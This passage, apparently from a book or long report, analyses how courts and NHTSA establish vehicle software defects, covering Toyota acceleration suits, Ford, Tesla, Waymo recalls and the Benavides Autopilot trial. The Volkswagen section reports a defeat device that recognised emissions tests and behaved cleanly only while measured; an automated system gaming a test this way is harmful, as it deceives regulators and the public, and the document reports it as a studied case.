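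It also matters who decides what can't be tested. Nobody could have reproduced the exact failure that St. John's car may have suffered, but an engineer could have corrupted a test car's memory at random many thousands of times and counted how often the throttle opened from idle. The result would not have proved what happened at the school, but it would have shown the jury whether Muckenhirn's shotgun blast was a realistic danger or a remote one.

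### How much each expert could say

Toyota had asked the court to exclude all or part of the testimony of thirteen experts. Selna accepted that no expert alone could connect an identified defect to the crash, but he did not think any of them had to. Each could testify about part of the case if that testimony was relevant and reliable.

He relied on *Jarvis v. Ford* (2002), in which a driver said her nearly new Ford Aerostar van had surged while she was braking. Her expert blamed the cruise control. The jury found Ford negligent, the trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, restored it. The appeals court said the jury could consider the expert's testimony even though the testimony did not conclusively show which defect had made the cruise control malfunction.

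In the Toyota case, Barr was free to explain task death, its possible causes and the weaknesses of the watchdog and the monitor chip, and to tell the jury that one fail-safe would have acted only if St. John had taken all pressure off the brake for about a fifth of a second. She had said that she took her foot off the brake before the car surged, which would count against her if she had fully released it for that long. The judge noted that nobody had asked her about fractions of a second while she was alive.

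But none of the software experts could testify that software had caused the crash. Without the full-throttle bug, the many causes they had identified were only possibilities. The judge called the remaining connection "too tenuous". The experts also could not testify that St. John had been pressing the brake, because they had not been there, and could say only that their opinions assumed it.

The judge also barred Barr from discussing the death of Task X, which set the throttle, because a frozen throttle did not fit a car starting from rest. This seems to conflict with a later part of the same order, where he listed the experts' account of Task X among the evidence from which a jury could infer a defect.

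### Why the claim survived

Toyota asked for summary judgment. It argued that the estate had not identified a defect and had no physical or traceable evidence that one had opened the throttle. It also argued that St. John must have pressed the accelerator.

Georgia law governed the claim, and Georgia courts had been generous to plaintiffs whose evidence had disappeared. In *Firestone v. King* (1978), a tyre blowout destroyed the material that would have shown whether the tyre was defective. The court let the plaintiff use circumstantial evidence, since otherwise a maker would escape liability whenever "the defect causes its own destruction". In another case, a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher could still try to prove a defect, even though a maintenance worker had thrown the extinguisher away.

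Those were manufacturing defects, but the estate alleged a design defect. Selna found no published Georgia decision on whether circumstantial evidence was enough to prove a design defect. As a federal judge applying state law, he therefore had to predict what the Georgia Supreme Court would do. He predicted that it would treat the two kinds of defect alike here, because the Camry's computer did not record its own software failures, and that it would not make the plaintiff "trace the untraceable". This was one trial judge's prediction, and it did not bind the courts of Georgia or anywhere else.

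Other federal judges had read Georgia law less favorably to plaintiffs. In *Justice v. Ford* (2012), the owners of a parked Ford Expedition that caught fire blamed a switch, but their own expert would not say that the switch had probably caused the fire. The court ruled for Ford, reasoning that if the expert could not determine the cause from his inspection, jurors could not do so from ordinary experience. Selna conceded that the estate would lose if this reasoning were binding. He declined to follow it because it rested on other federal decisions and, in his view, did not reflect what Georgia's own courts had said.

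Toyota also cited cases rejecting the idea that a malfunction is itself evidence of an original defect. A truck's brakes can fail because of a defect, a bad repair or a heavy trailer. In another case, airbags failed to deploy in a car that had covered 50,000 miles in three years, and the plaintiffs had no expert to rule out other causes.

The judge answered that everyone in those cases agreed that something had malfunctioned and disagreed about why, whereas here the parties disagreed about whether the car had malfunctioned at all. If jurors believed that St. John had not pressed the accelerator, they would themselves have ruled out the only competing cause. They could judge her honesty as well as any engineer could, and the court had to assume that she was telling the truth when it decided a motion for summary judgment. The judge suggested asking the jury to state separately in its verdict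 whether she had pressed the accelerator.

This reasoning is persuasive about the pedal, but less so about a defect. The Camry was about four years old, and a car of that age can malfunction without having been defective when Toyota sold it. The estate's second theory was that corrosion had made the throttle stick, and the jury would have had to decide whether the corrosion resulted from a defect in the car as sold. The steering illustration is also a less close comparison than it looks, because that driver had an expert who said that a defect had caused the crash, and the judge had just forbidden St. John's software experts to say anything similar.

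So the jurors would have had to infer that what could have happened did happen, without a software expert's opinion on that inference. I can think of no reason why they could never do so sensibly.

The experts knew how the software could fail, but only the driver knew, or believed she knew, where her foot was. She knew nothing about the software. A juror who believed both her and the experts could reasonably conclude that the car was at fault.

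The design-defect claim could therefore go to trial, as could a claim for failure to warn. The judge dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim, which the estate was no longer pursuing. He also dismissed the negligence claim, because Georgia does not recognise negligent design as a separate ground. His order decided that a reasonable jury could find for the estate, not that the Camry was defective.

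On the design claim, the estate also offered safer alternatives. The judge excluded testimony about Toyota's version of the ordinary brake override, which compares the brake and accelerator pedals, because it would have been useless if the command to open the throttle had not come from the accelerator pedal. He admitted testimony about an override that compares the brake with the throttle itself, and about an extra pump that would have kept the power brakes working.

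### What a missing record proves

Selna reasoned that if the Camry had tracked its software failures, the lack of a recorded failure would have supported Toyota. Because the car did not track them, the lack of evidence was "merely inconclusive".

A little arithmetic supports him. Let d be the probability that the computer would record a software failure of the relevant kind, and assume that it never records one that did not happen. If the record is empty, then

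odds of a software failure afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − d).

Suppose a juror starts with even odds between a software failure and a pedal error. If the car's computer records nine in ten software failures, an empty record lowers the odds of a software failure to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If the computer never records such failures, the odds stay even. The missing record then neither helps nor hurts the plaintiff, who still needs other evidence.

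A court could go further and hold the missing record against the manufacturer, especially if the manufacturer had chosen not to keep one. Nigel Jones, another of the estate's experts, described the omission as a conscious design choice. The judge did not go that far, but his approach still gives a company with sound software a reason to log failures, because an empty log would be a good defence. If courts instead required a trace in every case, manufacturers would be legally safest keeping no record of failures.

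### Voluntary coding standards

Toyota objected to testimony about MISRA C, a voluntary coding standard that its code had violated many times. Judge Selna ruled that Toyota could raise the standard's voluntary status on cross-examination, but that this was no reason to exclude the testimony. Under Georgia's risk-utility test, the question is whether the manufacturer acted reasonably in choosing its design, so what Toyota could have done differently when it wrote the software was relevant.

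Under this ruling, the jury may weigh the breach of a voluntary standard along with everything else, including the company's explanation that it had its own rules, but the breach does not by itself prove a defect. The judge did not decide whether MISRA C counted as an "industry standard" under Georgia law, although the estate had evidence that two other major carmakers used it. He stopped one expert, Steven Loudon, from telling the jury what Toyota had understood about the importance of such standards, because an engineer has no special knowledge of what a company was thinking.

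Toyota's broader complaint was that much of this evidence was unrelated to the crash. Jones had listed forty "major mistakes" in the software. Toyota's motion discussed only two of them, saying it did not want to bore the court with the rest, and the judge excluded only one. Still, Toyota's concern was reasonable, because jurors who hear days of testimony about badly written code may treat it as evidence of what happened at the school.

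### Barr in two courtrooms

Patricia Parrish, the Oklahoma state judge in Bookout's case, denied Toyota's motion against Barr before trial, on 24 September 2013, according to press coverage reposted by Cole Legal Group (2013). Many of the slides Barr showed the jury cite his report for *St. John*. The engineering was largely the same, but in Oklahoma he could say much more about the crash.

| Subject | What Barr could say in *St. John* | What he told the *Bookout* jury |
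|---|---|---|
| Task death in general | Its causes and possible effects | Its causes and possible effects |
| Death of Task X | Nothing specific | It was the centre of his theory |
| Cause of the crash | No opinion | More likely than not, undetected death of Task X |
| Pedal misapplication | Only that he assumed it had not happened | It could not explain the crash |

The last row comes from a trial exchange that *Embedded Expert* (2013) quotes from the transcript. Toyota's lawyer suggested that a simple pedal error could account for the accident, and Barr answered, "No, it cannot." He said that the skid marks were incompatible with a pedal error, but the marks alone can't show that.

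The facts explain part of the difference. Bookout's car was already moving when she lost control, so a throttle frozen by a dead task fitted her account far better than it fitted St. John's. But Barr could not name the exact software defect in either case, and the federal judge gave that as the main reason for barring his testimony on causation. If Parrish had taken the same view, the Oklahoma jurors would have had to make the final inference about causation themselves. They might well have made it, since one of the plaintiffs' lawyers thought the skid marks had mattered a great deal.

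Specialists outside the case found the testimony hard to assess. After reading part of the transcript, Ladkin (2013) wrote in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that he still had no clear idea what Barr's team had identified in the code.

### The Ford owners who lost

In March 2018, the judge in a case against Ford excluded testimony from two of the experts in *St. John*, Koopman and Marthinus van Schoor. Owners of Ford vehicles built between 2002 and 2010 claimed that the electronic throttle control was defective and should have had a brake override. Most of those still in the case said their vehicles had accelerated unintentionally. None claimed an injury or damaged property. They wanted compensation because, they said, the defect made their vehicles worth less than they had paid.

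*Lance Belville v. Ford Motor Company* (Agee, 2019) is a decision by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia, where the Ford owners had sued. They argued that worn or dirty pedal sensors could send false signals that Ford's fail-safes would not catch. To test this, Koopman replaced the sensors' signals with his own voltages in the accelerator wiring of two Fords. He found that the vehicle would accelerate if at least two of the three signals were within a certain range and close to each other.

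The trial judge accepted that these voltages opened the throttle, but Koopman had chosen them to do so and had not shown that degraded sensors ever produced them. The judge said the test "essentially mimicked intentional acceleration". Todd Hubing, an electrical engineer at Clemson University, had used a similar method, and his evidence had a similar gap. When Ford's lawyer asked whether he had ever physically seen two such faults occur together, he replied, "how would we do that?" and said that physical evidence of it would be basically impossible to find.

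The expert evidence had other weaknesses. None of the experts had examined a plaintiff's vehicle. Nearly every owner said the brakes had failed to overcome the acceleration, but in Koopman's tests the brakes did restrain it. Some owners had seen the accelerator pedal move up and down without a foot on it, which suggests a mechanical fault. Van Schoor's position was weaker still because the owners' own lawyers had conceded that he would not offer an opinion on the defect.

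The experts explained the lack of real examples by saying that the defect left no evidence. The trial judge replied that this "shifts the burden to Ford to prove the negative". He excluded all three experts and gave Ford summary judgment. The Fourth Circuit affirmed, adding that a safer alternative design does not prove that the existing one is defective, and that Ford had no duty to warn of an unproven danger.

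In *Nease v. Ford* (2017), the appeals court had already overturned a verdict for an injured driver because the trial judge let the jury decide whether the plaintiff's expert was reliable, a question the judge should have decided. Agee contrasted that failure with the careful screening of experts in *Belville*.

### Why St. John got further

The Ford judge's remark about the burden of proof partly rejects the reasoning in *St. John*, but the plaintiffs in the two cases also asked courts to infer different things. St. John's estate had a sworn, detailed account of one crash, and jurors who believed it could infer a defect from the malfunction. The Ford owners claimed that thousands of vehicles shared a defect, including vehicles that might never have surged. The malfunction doctrine starts from an incident that harmed someone, so it offers little to an owner whose claim is about resale value.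 Many of the Ford owners did describe incidents, but Koopman knew of them only through the formal complaint, and no expert tied any of them to the alleged defect. If the log is missing, a court can excuse a plaintiff for having no trace of the fault, but the plaintiff still needs evidence that something went wrong.

Access to the code also mattered. The Toyota experts had spent many months with the source code and could explain how a fault would spread through the program. Hubing had to assign a fixed value to one of Ford's three sensor signals without knowing how Ford's software would treat it. The owners cited an opinion by Loudon, who had also worked on the Toyota case, but admitted that it was not in the record, so neither court could consider it.

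The Toyota and Ford tests differed less in realism than the Ford rulings might suggest. The Toyota experts had also created their faults by hand, killing software tasks in test cars, and had never seen a task fail in ordinary driving. In *St. John*, another expert had built a throttle designed to stick and tried it in a newer Camry. Selna held that objections to such tests generally affected the weight of the evidence, which was for the jury to decide. The Ford judge treated much the same kind of objection as a reason to exclude the evidence.

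Both trial judges had discretion over whether to admit the expert evidence. The Fourth Circuit reviewed the *Belville* ruling only for abuse of that discretion, so its decision does not require every court to exclude tests with injected voltages. *St. John* does not require other judges to admit similar evidence either, even in Georgia. Rule 702 has also become more explicit since 2013 about what the side offering an expert must show. A plaintiff who brought St. John's case today could expect more difficulty overcoming objections that the judge then left to the jury.

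## How do regulators show a defect without finding its cause?

A driver who sues over a crash has to connect a fault to that crash, but NHTSA can decide that a class of vehicles is dangerous without explaining any one accident. A carmaker that learns of a safety defect must notify the owners and, since 1974, repair the cars for free. If NHTSA suspects a defect the maker has not reported, it usually opens a preliminary evaluation, may upgrade that to an engineering analysis, and can finally order a recall. A maker that refuses can force the government to prove the defect in court, but most makers agree to a recall long before that.

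### The broken wheels

The 1966 statute says that "defect" includes any defect in performance, construction, components or materials, which doesn't explain what a defect is. Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, gave the word a usable meaning. General Motors had fitted a three-piece wheel to about 200,000 pickup trucks, and some of the wheels broke. The company blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks with heavy campers. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners describing 436 failures, and a statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503, which is still under 0.2% of the 810,000 wheels sold.

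The appeals court held that a part has a defect when a significant number of units fail in normal operation. Normal operation includes abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, such as some overloading, but failures from ordinary ageing and wear do not count. The court rejected the trial judge's view that a large number of failures was a defect whatever had caused them. It also rejected General Motors' argument that only failures in correctly loaded trucks should count.

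In court, the test works like this:

1. The government shows a significant number of failures that age and wear do not explain. "Significant" means more than trivial, and depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts, and how much safety depends on the part.
2. The court presumes that the failures happened in normal operation.
3. The manufacturer can defeat the presumption by proving that gross, unforeseeable abuse was responsible. Leventhal's example was loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds.

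The government must also show that the failures create an unreasonable risk of accidents. Nobody disputed that a wheel breaking on the road creates such a risk.

Regulators do not need an engineering explanation to show a defect. A finding of defect, Leventhal wrote, "may be based exclusively on the performance record" of the vehicle or component. He could allow this because the statute aims to prevent accidents, and the rules for awarding damages in private lawsuits do not control it. For the same reason, a recall does not by itself prove that a defect caused a particular crash.

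The government did not win outright. General Motors was entitled to a trial on its abuse defence because some of the government's own witnesses had carried very heavy loads, including one whose loaded truck weighed 9,700 pounds.

### Skids and surges

The same court set a limit thirteen years later, in a case about the brakes of General Motors' 1980 X-cars. NHTSA alleged that the rear wheels locked too early and made the cars spin. It had received more than 4,000 complaints, and twelve experienced drivers testified to skids unlike any they had experienced in other cars. The court nevertheless upheld a verdict for the company in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (Starr, 1988).

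Unlike a broken wheel, a skid may be the fault of the car, the driver or the road, so NHTSA had to show that these skids would not have happened without a defect. Tests of 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars found nothing unusual about the X-car's brakes, and nobody managed to reproduce the incidents. The complaints were also a questionable measure of how often the cars skidded. NHTSA had released film of an X-car spinning out of control, which an estimated 53 million people saw on television, and more reports arrived in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years.

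Starr was careful not to require an engineering explanation, but he held that when the evidence is circumstantial, a judge may count the lack of one against the government.

Unintended acceleration is much more like the skids than the wheels, because the driver's foot may be responsible and complaints about Toyotas also jumped after news coverage. If NHTSA had taken Toyota to court over its electronics with only complaints as evidence, it could well have lost, so it mattered a good deal that NASA's engineers had looked for a mechanism and found none they thought likely.

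### Autopilot and the inattentive driver

In 2016, NHTSA said in guidance that its authority over defects covers software, including software that drives the car. Its largest test of that position so far has been Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas using the system.

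NHTSA treated drivers' inattention as part of the problem with the design, which answered Tesla's obvious defence that an attentive driver would have braked. This extends the reasoning of the Wheels case. If a maker must allow for owners who overload a truck, it must also allow for drivers who stop paying attention to a car that steers itself.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Investigators excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or the data were inconclusive. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died.

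For 109 of these frontal crashes, the investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. In 59 of them, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels more than 500 feet. Among 135 incidents with suitable data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet these drivers had satisfied the checks Tesla used to make sure they were paying attention.

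Inattentive people crash all sorts of cars, so NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other makers' systems. It found that Tesla was an outlier in combining weak checks on the driver with software that would operate in a wide range of conditions. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off if the driver persisted, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The evidence supports the claim that a foreseeable kind of misuse kept leading to avoidable crashes. It doesn't show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall, which would require reliable crash rates.

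Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars and estimates that 100% of them have the defect, which is that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla reported nothing in the space for the cause. It also said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

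The remedy was an over-the-air update. It made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching the system on and off, added checks for use away from controlled-access highways, and eventually suspended drivers from using the system if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. None of the changes Tesla listed would make the software better at recognising a parked fire engine.

Four months later, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update, and the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars had also raised concerns. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had released other, apparently related updates outside the recall. According to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026),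 nearly 99% of the cars had received the remedy by January 2026, but that figure does not measure whether drivers were paying more attention.

### Full Self-Driving

Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, handles city streets as well as highways, but the driver must still supervise it. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with a test version of the system. The official summary, reproduced in *Full self-driving software may cause crash* (2023), describes cars that might go straight from a turn-only lane or enter a junction with a stop sign without fully stopping. Here the defect was in how the software drove, and Tesla's update was meant to change that.

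In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. The system relies entirely on cameras, and a separate function is supposed to detect when glare, dust or fog has degraded the image and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system gave no alert until immediately before impact, if at all. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

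Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) notes that this stage typically precedes a potential recall.

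Another investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or changed lanes into oncoming traffic. NHTSA had 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). Traffic laws already define what counts as a failure, so investigators can establish that a car ran a red light without knowing how its network classifies traffic lights.

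NHTSA does not pursue every repeated malfunction. Tesla drivers made consistent complaints that their cars braked suddenly with nothing in front of them, but NHTSA closed its investigation, citing a low demonstrated hazard. In April 2026 it also closed an investigation into a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. The incidents were few and minor, and Electrek reported that Tesla had issued six updates, the last of which added object detections from a separate neural network. NHTSA stated in both cases that closing the investigation was not a finding that no defect existed. Both decisions depended on the requirement of unreasonable risk, which was never in dispute in the Wheels case.

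A person can ask NHTSA to open an investigation without submitting much evidence. In October 2026, the agency began considering a request to investigate about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis for speeding in school zones. The supporting evidence was three links to videos, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo's cars have no human driver, so the company can't blame a skid or a missed signal on driver error. That removes the main difficulty in the X-car case, although the road or the driver of another car may still be at fault. Waymo also owns the cars, and can update them or take them off a road without asking anyone to opt in.

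A robotaxi combines learned models with ordinary code, and NHTSA did not have to work out which had failed when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. It opened an investigation in the autumn of 2025, after a Waymo car went around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote to reassure the district about software updates (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the defect as cars stopping for a bus and then moving off again while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. It also mentions features meant to keep the cars from holding up buses.

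Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, three weeks before it filed the recall. The fix doesn't seem to have been enough. Another incident happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, began investigating it along with the earlier ones.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. The news site Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as finding that "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the software fix. This shows that the fix was incomplete, but it doesn't show that the fix was useless, because the agency may have been counting over a longer period after the fix than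 before it, and people in Austin had started looking for violations. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

The company made three more recalls in 2026:

- In May, it reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars could detect the water, so the fault lay in the response. All the affected cars had received an interim remedy.
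- In November, it recalled 4,488 cars after they had entered closed freeway lanes eleven times. As Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported, Waymo had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways.
- A further recall of the same 4,488 cars concerned their failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

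The freeway recall shows that a regulator can get a failure prevented without knowing its cause, since the failure can't happen while the cars stay off freeways. Letting them back on is harder to justify. If nobody can identify the faulty part, the only evidence that an update works is more driving without the failure. Each software remedy then needs its own performance record, and the school-bus query amounts to a second investigation, into how a remedy performed.

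### When someone did find the code

In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, by contrast, researchers eventually found the software routine responsible. Environmental regulators handled the case, not NHTSA, but the order of events is still instructive.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Yet both cars met the limit in the laboratory. The researchers published their results in 2014 without knowing why the road and laboratory results differed.

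Volkswagen blamed various technical problems and recalled cars that December for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars and found that emissions on the road were still too high. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the 2016 models without a proper explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a defeat device, in this case software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test.

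*How They Did It* (Contag et al., 2017) describes how the defeat device worked. The researchers analysed the compiled program from the engine computer, with the help of technical documents that had circulated among car tuners. The device compared the distance the car had travelled over time with the pattern of a standard test. The engine ran cleanly while the two matched and switched to a dirtier mode once they diverged. The researchers then built a tool to search about 900 versions of engine software and found a possible defeat device in more than 400.

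The discrepancy on the road came first, followed by the failed repair, the confession, and finally a published account of the code. Starting with the code would have been hard, because engine software constantly changes modes for good reasons and the routine's label suggested that it dealt with noise. The researchers could recognise the routine because others had already established what the cars did.

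Finding the code still helped, because it explained the cars' behaviour and gave investigators a way to search other cars. It was also strong evidence of intent, since there is no innocent reason to program a car to recognise a test and pollute more afterwards. A regulator could make the same comparison between road and laboratory for a learned model, but might not find a routine that explains the difference.

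The Volkswagen case also shows the danger of accepting a remedy without understanding the fault. The company later admitted using software updates, which it had presented as improvements, to make the cars better at recognising tests.

### Why concealment cost more than the defects

In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. It agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of far larger sums to buy back cars and compensate owners.

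Toyota's largest penalty also followed deception. In March 2014, it paid $1.2 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors charged it with wire fraud but agreed to drop the charge if it kept to certain conditions. Toyota admitted that it had misled the public about floor mats that could trap the accelerator and pedals that could stick. In 2009, it had recalled some models over the mats and assured customers that it had dealt with the root cause, although it knew that other models had the same problem. It was also hiding the sticking pedals from NHTSA.

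The agreement had nothing to do with software. Prosecutors did not allege that Toyota had covered up a bug, and Toyota did not admit to doing so. People may assume otherwise because the agreement came five months after the Oklahoma verdict over Jean Bookout's Camry.

The difference in size arises partly because Congress caps the civil penalties for failing to report or repair a defect, while fraud penalties can be far larger. The cap was $400,000 in the Wheels case, where the trial judge ordered General Motors to pay $100,000. In April 2010, Toyota paid the maximum at the time, about $16.4 million, for reporting its sticking pedals late.

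Concealment is also easier to prove than a software defect. Prosecutors can use a company's own emails to compare what it knew with what it told people, without having to explain why a car surged. This works equally well for a learned model. The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, later paid penalties over an incomplete account of a crash. Severe penalties also make practical sense because NHTSA gets much of its evidence from manufacturers, so a company that lies to it weakens the whole system. But punishing concealment does little about a company that never looked for the problem, and nothing for people hurt by a failure that everyone reported honestly.

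### Complaints about the regulator

Critics have long said NHTSA lacks software expertise. It had to borrow NASA's engineers to examine Toyota's code, and in 2012 a National Research Council committee advised it to draw on more outside specialists in electronics. The agency set up an internal council on vehicle electronics and software, as Congress had directed that year. In the Autopilot investigation, it relied on crash analysis, hands-on tests of cars, and the study of driver behavior.

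Another answer is that, under the Wheels decision, an agency does not have to find the cause of a defect, so it does not have to read every program. I find this only half convincing. An agency that cannot explain a fault can still get a recall from a company that would rather settle, but in a contested case the lack of an explanation can count against the government, as it did with the X-cars. An agency that does not understand a fault is also less able to judge the repair.

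Regulators' reliance on makers' data is a more serious problem. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, but they can report only the crashes they know about. NHTSA found that Tesla's cars mostly send crash data when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-recorded crashes. If the antenna breaks or there is no mobile signal, the company may not learn of even a severe crash. In the low-visibility investigation, NHTSA concluded that Tesla may have reported too few crashes because of limitations in how it stored and labelled its data.

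The gaps can also be unfair to Tesla. Most of its competitors wait for customers to report crashes, so a company that collects data automatically will appear to have more crashes. NHTSA replied that it had looked at what happened in each crash, including how long the hazard was visible and whether the driver could have avoided it, rather than simply comparing crash counts. That is a good reply about the defect, but it leaves the actual crash rate unknown. Outsiders can check very little of this. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on three more fatal crashes in partly redacted federal records.

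Investigations are slow as well. The Autopilot recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its inquiry, and the low-visibility investigation took 17 months to reach its second stage. In 2023, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA's defects office was missing its own deadlines, and the agency agreed to make changes. Some of the delay leads to better evidence, since investigators had to go through those 956 crashes. NHTSA can also move faster when the failure is obvious and the company cooperates. In the school-bus case, the recall came within two months. That speed had a drawback, because the recall adopted a fix that Waymo had already installed, and a year later NHTSA was investigating whether it had ever worked properly.

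## What did the Tesla Autopilot trials turn on?

NHTSA could build its case against Autopilot from hundreds of crashes, but a plaintiff suing Tesla has to prove what caused one of them. Few plaintiffs have reached a jury, because suits over Tesla crashes are often dismissed or settled (Fortune, 2025). The main exception is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a federal jury in Miami awarded about $243 million against the company in August 2025.

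In this case, unlike the Toyota lawsuits, it was clear which pedal the driver was pressing. He was pressing the accelerator and not looking at the road, and he said so within minutes. The dispute was over whether Tesla shared the blame for a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided.

### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home to the Florida Keys from his office in Boca Raton, about 100 miles away. The last stretch was Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road that ends at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes what happened there.

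McGee had switched on Autopilot. Because this was not a highway, its cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and drove at 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. He was on the phone with an airline to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down to find it. The car ran the stop sign, crossed the junction and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

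The car's software had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not brake or sound an alarm. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the display had shown McGee a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Autopilot then switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, with another visual alert but no recorded reason.

McGee repeatedly ignored the system's warnings. If a driver failed to respond to several reminders to hold the wheel, Autopilot shut off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He had learned that he could clear one by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive. On average, he was using Autopilot again two and a half minutes after a strikeout. He had one strikeout earlier on the day of the crash.

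### Which claims reached the jury

Benavides's estate and Angulo made four claims against Tesla. In June 2025, Judge Bloom let two of them, design defect and failure to warn, go to trial.

The judge dismissed the manufacturing-defect claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. Their lawyers asked her to wait, arguing that mistakes in developing artificial intelligence might count as manufacturing defects and that experts had not yet worked out how to classify them. She called this argument "specious" and said that new technology did not relieve the plaintiffs of their burden of proof.

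The fourth claim was negligent misrepresentation, based on what Tesla had told the public about Autopilot. This claim failed too, because Florida requires the person suing to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said. Tesla's marketing still mattered at trial because it was relevant to what drivers expected of the car.

### What the plaintiffs blamed

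The plaintiffs relied mainly on two experts, Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, and Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs accidents. Both argued that Tesla should never have let McGee use Autopilot on Card Sound Road. Tesla's manual said the automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads, and warned against using it where there might be pedestrians. These limits describe what engineers call an operational design domain, the conditions a system is built for. But the car let drivers switch on the steering almost anywhere.

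Tesla could have prevented this by geofencing, which means using the car's location to limit where a feature works. The car already used map data to identify the class of road, which is how it could limit McGee's cruising speed. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond.

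Tesla answered that the industry's guidance left drivers to decide when to use such a system. It also said that in 2019 only General Motors could geofence its system, and that this system let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The plaintiffs' evidence about other carmakers was weaker than it sounded. They cited both Cadillac and General Motors, but Cadillac is a General Motors brand, and the Ford system Cummings mentioned did not reach customers until 2021. One competitor's use of geofencing shows that it was possible but is weak evidence that it was normal.

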